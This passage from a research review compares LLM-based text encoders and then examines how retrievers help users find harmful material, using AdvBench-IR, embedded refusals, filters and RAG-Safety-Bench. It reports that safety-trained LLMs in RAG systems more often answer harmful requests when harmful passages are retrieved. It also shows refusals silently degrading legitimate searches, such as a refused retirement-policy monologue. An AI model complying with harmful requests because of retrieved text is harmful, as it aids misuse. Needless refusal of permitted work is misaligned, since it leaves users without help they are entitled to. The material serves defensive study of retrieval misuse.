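The method did better on BRIGHT, a benchmark in which finding the right document takes reasoning, such as working out which theorem would help solve a maths problem. BRIGHT scores the first ten results and gives more credit for relevant documents near the top. All four sizes of Qwen-3 improved. The smallest rose from 10.8 to 11.6, the 4B model from 15.7 to 18.8, and the 8B model from 14.9 to 20.2. The 8B model's relative gain of 35.6% looks especially large because its baseline was weak, lower than the 4B model's.

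To separate the effects of the alignment and reconstruction losses, the researchers retrained Qwen-3-4B with one at a time and tested it on ten MTEB tasks. The full method scored 67.9, alignment alone scored 67.5, and reconstruction alone scored 43.1, so reconstruction does almost nothing for embedding quality.

The reconstruction loss makes the embeddings decodable. When the model was trained with both losses, GPT-4.1 mini judged 81% to 83% of the decoded texts to be valid continuations of the query, depending on the dataset. Without reconstruction, the figure was 0% or 1%, and a question asking for a definition of artificial intelligence decoded into a puzzle about pairs of numbers. A valid continuation isn't necessarily a correct answer, as the Florida example suggests, but decoding gives developers a way to investigate why a search went wrong, which most embeddings don't offer.

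The team also tried a supervised teacher, which raised Qwen-3-8B's score to 63.8, still below the teacher's own 65.7. They think the student fell short because supervised encoders learn which passages are relevant to which queries, and so represent the content of an answer less faithfully. The student passed the teacher, at 66.0, only when they also trained the LLM with LoRA and used hard negatives from labelled data. They recommend the method mainly for cases where labelled pairs are scarce.

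### LLM-based encoders in 2026

The leading encoders of 2026 are mostly converted LLMs, and they score far higher than either of BehnamGhader's methods. In October 2026, Qwen3-Embedding-8B averaged 75.23 on the second English version of MTEB, according to Future AGI's *Best Embedding Models in 2026 on the Live MTEB Leaderboard*. *LLM2Vec-Gen* reached 61.9 on the same version. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since Jina AI's *jina-embeddings-v5-text-small* (2026) scores 71.7 with 677 million parameters.

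Training data is a more likely explanation. Microsoft (2026) trained its Harrier models on more than 2 billion text pairs, followed by over 10 million higher-quality examples. The largest Harrier model ranked first on the multilingual version of MTEB in April with a score of 74.3, and it still led in October. *LLM2Vec-Gen* used 160,000 questions and no labels, so it makes more sense to compare it with other methods under the same restriction.

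Small differences on these leaderboards mean little. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks* (2026) points out that rankings depend critically on how one combines the scores from different tasks. On the October list from Future AGI, a model with an average score of 74.75 ranked above one with 75.97.

Developers still disagree about LLM2Vec's central step, removing the causal mask. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), a paper on NVIDIA's models for searching images of documents, calls this step common practice and reports a substantial improvement. *ShiftRAG* (2026) treats it as necessary for retrieval. Its evidence is a plot in which embeddings trained with and without the mask form separate groups, which shows that they differ but not which are better. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) applies LLM2Vec's training steps one by one to study how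 bidirectional attention changes a model's representations of words.

Critics argue that removing the mask conflicts with how the LLM was trained. *Making Text Embedders Few-Shot Learners* (2024) lists LLM2Vec among the methods it departs from, and keeps causal attention to preserve the model's ability to learn from examples in its input. *Learn Before Represent* (2026) compared the two approaches directly and found that causal attention gave better results. However, its models had first been trained to compress text into a few tokens using causal attention, and its authors think removing the mask disrupted this ability, so the result may not apply to models without that training.

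Some developers keep the causal mask. *Compass-Embedding v4* (2026), an encoder for online shopping, uses causal attention and takes the last token's representation as the embedding. Microsoft's *harrier-oss-v1* also uses the last token, which suggests that it keeps causal attention too. LLM2Vec's results may help explain why both approaches are still used. If training on 1.5 million labelled examples reduced the benefit of the conversion to about a point, the benefit may be even smaller for a model trained on billions of pairs.

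LLMs can also do an encoder's work without being converted into one. In *The Embedder's Dilemma*, El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee (2026) compared ten LLMs with 26 encoders on 37 tasks drawn from MTEB. The best LLM, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 77.6 and the best encoder 77.2, a difference well within statistical noise. Running the tasks cost $154 with Gemini and 11 cents with the encoder. Gemini was clearly better at retrieval (64.5 against 56.0), but the LLMs had the whole document collection in their prompt, which was possible only because each collection contained at most 415 documents.

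For larger collections, an encoder can find a shortlist for an LLM to reorder. On BRIGHT, this raised a strong encoder's score from 22.3 to 35.1, a much larger gain than *LLM2Vec-Gen* achieved by changing the embeddings, but it requires running an LLM on every shortlist. On BEIR, a set of more ordinary search tasks, the encoder scored 63.1 alone, compared with 60.3 for the best combination with a reranker.

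## Whether retrievers help people find harmful information

The methods in the previous section make retrievers better at matching queries with passages, whatever the subject. In *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval*, BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy (2025) measured how much current retrievers help people find harmful material.

Earlier research on retriever safety dealt mostly with corpus poisoning, in which someone plants false text in a collection so that people who ask innocent questions get wrong answers. The 2025 paper studies malicious users searching a collection that nobody has tampered with. Defences against planted text don't help here, because the retriever is doing what its developers trained it to do.

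### The AdvBench-IR test

The researchers started from AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. Because real harmful passages are hard to collect, they had an LLM write a matching document for each request. They checked the results with Llama Guard, a model that flags harmful text. They then split the documents into 1,796 passages of at most 100 tokens and mixed these with passages from English Wikipedia, which they treated as harmless. The requests and their harmful passages make up AdvBench-IR, which the team has released publicly, according to the project's web page, McGill NLP's *Malicious-IR*.

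The main score is top-k accuracy, the share of queries for which a correct passage is among the first k results. On AdvBench-IR, a correct passage is one written for that particular request, so a lower score is safer. The same retrievers also searched for answers to harmless questions from the Natural Questions and TriviaQA datasets.

Two of the six retrievers, DPR and Contriever, are older models that don't use LLMs. Developers built the other four from LLMs. The version of LLM2Vec in the test is based on Llama-3.1-8B and had training on labelled data. These are the results in percent:

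| Retriever | AdvBench-IR, top-1 | AdvBench-IR, top-5 | Any harmful passage, top-1 | Natural Questions, top-1 | Natural Questions, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 15.96 | 34.42 | 43.08 | 44.52 | 66.54 |
| Contriever | 50.19 | 71.92 | 90.77 | 40.58 | 66.51 |
| LLM2Vec | 61.35 | 81.92 | 99.04 | 50.91 | 75.87 |
| NV-Embed | 59.04 | 78.46 | 97.50 | 59.61 | 78.84 |
| Promptriever | 49.23 | 78.08 | 99.42 | 50.22 | 73.85 |
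| BGE-en-icl | 52.69 | 78.46 | 93.85 | 62.66 | 80.66 |

The third column of scores also counts harmful passages written for a different request. LLM2Vec's first result was harmful for 99.04% of the requests, so when it missed the passage written for a request, it nearly always returned another harmful one.

That column probably overstates the danger. Many of the requests are for instructions, and the sample passages in the paper are laid out in steps. Wikipedia has few passages like that, so a retriever that merely ranked instructions above encyclopedia articles would return harmful text almost every time. Adding harmless how-to guides to the collection would make the test fairer.

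The gap between strong and weak retrievers narrows when more results are counted. DPR had a matching passage in its first 100 results for 76.54% of the requests, while LLM2Vec had one in its first five for 81.92%. A determined user with a weak retriever has to read more but can still find most of the material.

LLM2Vec and Promptriever both use LLMs that had safety training, yet LLM2Vec had the highest AdvBench-IR scores. BehnamGhader and colleagues conclude that safety training carries over poorly to retrieval. This makes sense, because safety training mainly teaches an LLM what to write, and an encoder doesn't generate text. But the four LLM-based retrievers also differ in their training data and methods, so we can't tell from this comparison whether safety training had a small effect or none. A cleaner experiment would turn the same LLM into a retriever before and after its safety training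 and compare the two.

### Do harmful and harmless search improve together?

The 2025 paper describes retrievers' performance on harmful and harmless queries as strongly correlated. If that is right, retrievers will probably become riskier as they get better at search.

The claim holds broadly at top-5, where all four LLM-based retrievers beat both older ones on every dataset. At top-1, the older Contriever found the right harmful passage slightly more often than the LLM-based Promptriever (50.19% against 49.23%), although the paper states that the LLM-based retrievers did better on both kinds of test. BGE-en-icl was the best at harmless questions but third on harmful requests. Across the six retrievers, the correlation between AdvBench-IR and Natural Questions is about 0.48 for top-1 and 0.68 for top-5. The top-1 correlation is not strong, and six models are too few for a precise estimate.

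DPR and Contriever fit the claim worst. Contriever ranked the right harmful passage first about three times as often as DPR, yet had lower top-1 accuracy on Natural Questions. This is probably because DPR's developers trained it on question-answering data, including Natural Questions, whereas most AdvBench requests are commands. How well a retriever finds harmful passages may depend more on how well it handles unfamiliar kinds of text than on how well it finds answers to trivia questions. That would be a problem for developers, because handling unfamiliar text is one of the main things people want from a retriever.

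The researchers say they did not study searches for private information, such as someone's home address, and they warn that retrievers may favour text written by LLMs. An LLM wrote all the harmful passages and people wrote the Wikipedia ones, so this bias would make retrievers look more likely to return something harmful. It wouldn't explain how LLM2Vec so often picked the right passage out of 1,796 that the same LLM had written, so the 61.35% figure is more trustworthy than the 99.04% figure.

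Actual harm is also hard to infer from these scores. Llama Guard classifies passages as harmful or not, but it doesn't check whether their instructions would work. The test doesn't include keyword search for comparison, so it can't show how much modern retrievers add to what a user could already find.

The researchers also found that people can find more specific harmful material by exploiting instruction-following retrievers, which accept a plain-language description of what counts as relevant. In RAG systems, LLMs with safety training gave harmful answers more often when the retrieved passages were harmful.

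### Embedding a refusal

*LLM2Vec-Gen* appears to be the only later paper that reports scores on AdvBench-IR. Its encoders embed the LLM's likely answer, which for a harmful request should be a refusal.

Suppose the first number in an embedding reflects a dangerous subject and the second reflects law and ethics. A harmful guide is at (0.9, 0.1) and an article about the relevant laws is at (0.4, 0.8). An ordinary encoder puts the harmful request at (1, 0), so by dot product the guide scores 0.9 and the article 0.4. An encoder that embeds a refusal of the request might produce (0.5, 0.8) instead. The guide then scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.53 and the article 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84, so the article ranks first.

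An LLM can refuse a request, but a retriever still returns whatever text is closest to it. If the collection had no article about the law, the harmful guide might well rank first.

With *LLM2Vec-Gen*, the top-5 score on AdvBench-IR fell from 46.7 to 36.2 for Qwen-3-1.7B and from 54.2 to 45.0 for Qwen-3-8B. The paper reports the first drop as 22.6% relative to the starting score, or 10.5 percentage points in absolute terms. The larger model still retrieves more harmful text, and even with the new method it is only slightly safer than the 1.7B model without it.

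An earlier version of the paper reported a much larger improvement for the 1.7B model, from 46.7 to 26.5. The model's average MTEB score was 58.6 in both versions. Harmful retrieval seems to be far more sensitive to the details of training than general embedding quality is, so it would be unwise to rely on the exact size of the improvement.

BehnamGhader and colleagues attribute the improvement to the refusals. They point out that, for harmful requests, the representations of the added tokens were close to words such as "illegal" and "security", though their examples also include words from the requests themselves. Their experiment varying the LLM that wrote the training answers provides better evidence. Embedding models trained on answers from the smallest Qwen-3 model generally retrieved more harmful text than plain LLM2Vec did. The explanation predicts this result if that small model refuses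 less reliably, which it probably does.

The researchers also checked whether the scores fell only because every harmful request led to the same generic refusal, leaving the model unable to tell the requests apart. They compared the embeddings of all 520 requests with one another and found an average cosine similarity of 0.668, where 1 would mean the embeddings were identical. When the same model represented the requests instead of the answers, the average was 0.613, so very little of the variety was lost.

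They explain that the refusals name the subject the LLM declines to discuss. This may also be why the method doesn't prevent most harmful retrieval, because a refusal that names its subject is still fairly similar to passages about that subject.

### Why the two papers' scores don't compare

LLM2Vec scored 81.92 at top-5 in the 2025 paper and 54.2 as the 8B baseline in 2026, but the drop doesn't show progress in safety because the two models differ. The 2025 model was based on Llama and trained with labelled data, while the 2026 baseline uses Qwen-3 and was trained without labelled data. The 2026 model may just be worse at search. DPR has no safety mechanism, yet its score of 34.42 in the 2025 paper is lower than either of the *LLM2Vec-Gen* scores above.

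The two papers also describe the collection differently. In the 2025 paper, all 1,796 passages are harmful and the Wikipedia passages are extra. The 2026 paper, *LLM2Vec-Gen*, describes a collection of 1,796 passages that includes the Wikipedia ones. This may only be loose wording, but it affects what a lower score means. If the 2026 collection contained only the 1,796 harmful passages, a retriever that missed the right one would return another harmful passage.

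The score has a similar problem. The *LLM2Vec-Gen* paper defines it as how often a harmful passage appears in the first five results. Five of the six retrievers in the 2025 paper scored above 96% by that definition. The scores in the *LLM2Vec-Gen* paper are around 50, which suggests that the researchers again counted only passages written for each request. If so, a search counted as safe could still have returned harmful text written for another request. Reporting how often the first five results contained any harmful passage, as the 2025 paper did, would show how much safer the new models are.

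### The cost to harmless searches

A retriever that is bad at all searches will also find little harmful information, so the safety scores need to be read alongside ordinary retrieval scores. On the MTEB retrieval tasks, *LLM2Vec-Gen* scored about the same as unsupervised LLM2Vec with the 4B and 8B models, and raised the 1.7B model's score from 34.9 to 38.3. The 4B model's score fell slightly, and the appendix doesn't mention refusals as a cause. The safety gain therefore came with little or no loss in ordinary retrieval.

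These tasks cover subjects such as personal finance, climate claims and Unix, so they are unlikely to show the most obvious drawback of refusals. Refusals are more likely to cause problems for legitimate queries that sound harmful, such as a nurse's question about overdoses or a security engineer's question about a type of attack.

One training example in the appendix asks for a monologue in favour of forcing employees over 65 to retire. Qwen-3-8B wrote it after distancing itself from the idea, but Llama-3.1-8B refused. This suggests that a retriever built on that Llama model might embed a refusal when someone researches retirement policy. The user might never know, because poor search results don't look like a refusal.

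### Safer retrievers or filters

The 2025 paper calls for retrievers that can't carry out malicious requests but are still good at ordinary search. *LLM2Vec-Gen* presents the safety its method takes from the LLM as an advantage. The team presented a poster on the 2025 paper at the ACL conference in Vienna in July 2025. There seems to be no recorded talk or interview in which BehnamGhader discusses misuse, so her public position is what these papers state.

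The alternative is to leave the retriever unchanged and filter what goes into it or comes out of it. A filter can check the query before any search. *COMPASS* (2026), a paper on training search agents to be safer, includes a baseline in which OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B classifies each query, and the system skips retrieval if the query is classified as unsafe. A filter can be much larger than a practical encoder, and an operator can replace it without recomputing the embeddings for the whole collection. The system can also notify the user when a query is refused.

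Another option is to check what the retriever returns. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) adds checks at several stages, including one on the retrieved references, and tests that check on references that an LLM had rewritten to resemble phishing and malware pages. This is closer to corpus poisoning than to the problem BehnamGhader studies, because the user hasn't asked for anything harmful. The same kind of check could also catch harmful passages that a malicious user did ask for.

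Removing harmful text from the collection would work with any retriever, but it is difficult. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) built a test of 987 harmful questions and found the answers to all of them in Wikipedia, which AdvBench-IR treats as harmless. Removing those answers would mean cutting material from encyclopedia articles that most people read for good reasons.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested the part of the system that writes the final answer, the LLM. They gave five open-weight LLMs 346 of the questions and supplied the documents directly, so that a poor retriever couldn't make a system look safe by missing the harmful ones. They cite the 2025 paper among related work and object that earlier studies did not control what the retrieved documents contained. Without documents, the LLMs gave the correct harmful answer to between 6.4% and 26.0% of the questions.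 When one of the documents contained the answer, this rose to between 41.0% and 90.7%. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) likewise reports that retrieving web pages makes LLM agents more likely to comply with harmful requests.

A separate filter on the answers would help, but it would probably miss some harmful ones. Three safety models judged the responses in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, which counted a response as unsafe if at least two of them flagged it. They flagged fewer responses than had correctly given the harmful answer. Some of the answers they didn't flag may have been harmless in context, but operators use the same kinds of model to filter answers.

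The LLMs that were best at harmless questions tended to give fewer harmful answers when the document was available (a correlation of −0.70). This is weak evidence because it comes from only five models, but it is the opposite of what the 2025 paper found for retrievers. A more capable retriever finds more of what is asked for, including harmful documents, but a more capable LLM may also be better at recognizing what to refuse.

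*RAG-Safety-Bench* also offers some support for changing the retriever. When the LLMs received random, unrelated documents, they gave the correct harmful answer to at most 3.2% of the questions, less than with no documents. A retriever that returned unrelated passages for harmful requests might therefore make the system safer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser would not call this true safety, because the LLM may be declining only because it lacks information.

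Documents on the same subject that lacked the answer were less protective than random ones. They made Qwen-2.5-7B more likely to respond unsafely than without retrieval. This could be a problem for *LLM2Vec-Gen*, since refusals that name their subject may well lead to such passages.

These safeguards work only if the person running the search chooses to use them. The six retrievers in the 2025 paper are free to download, so someone who already has a collection of harmful documents can search it with a retriever that doesn't block harmful queries. Safer retrievers and filters are mainly useful to companies that run search services for other people.
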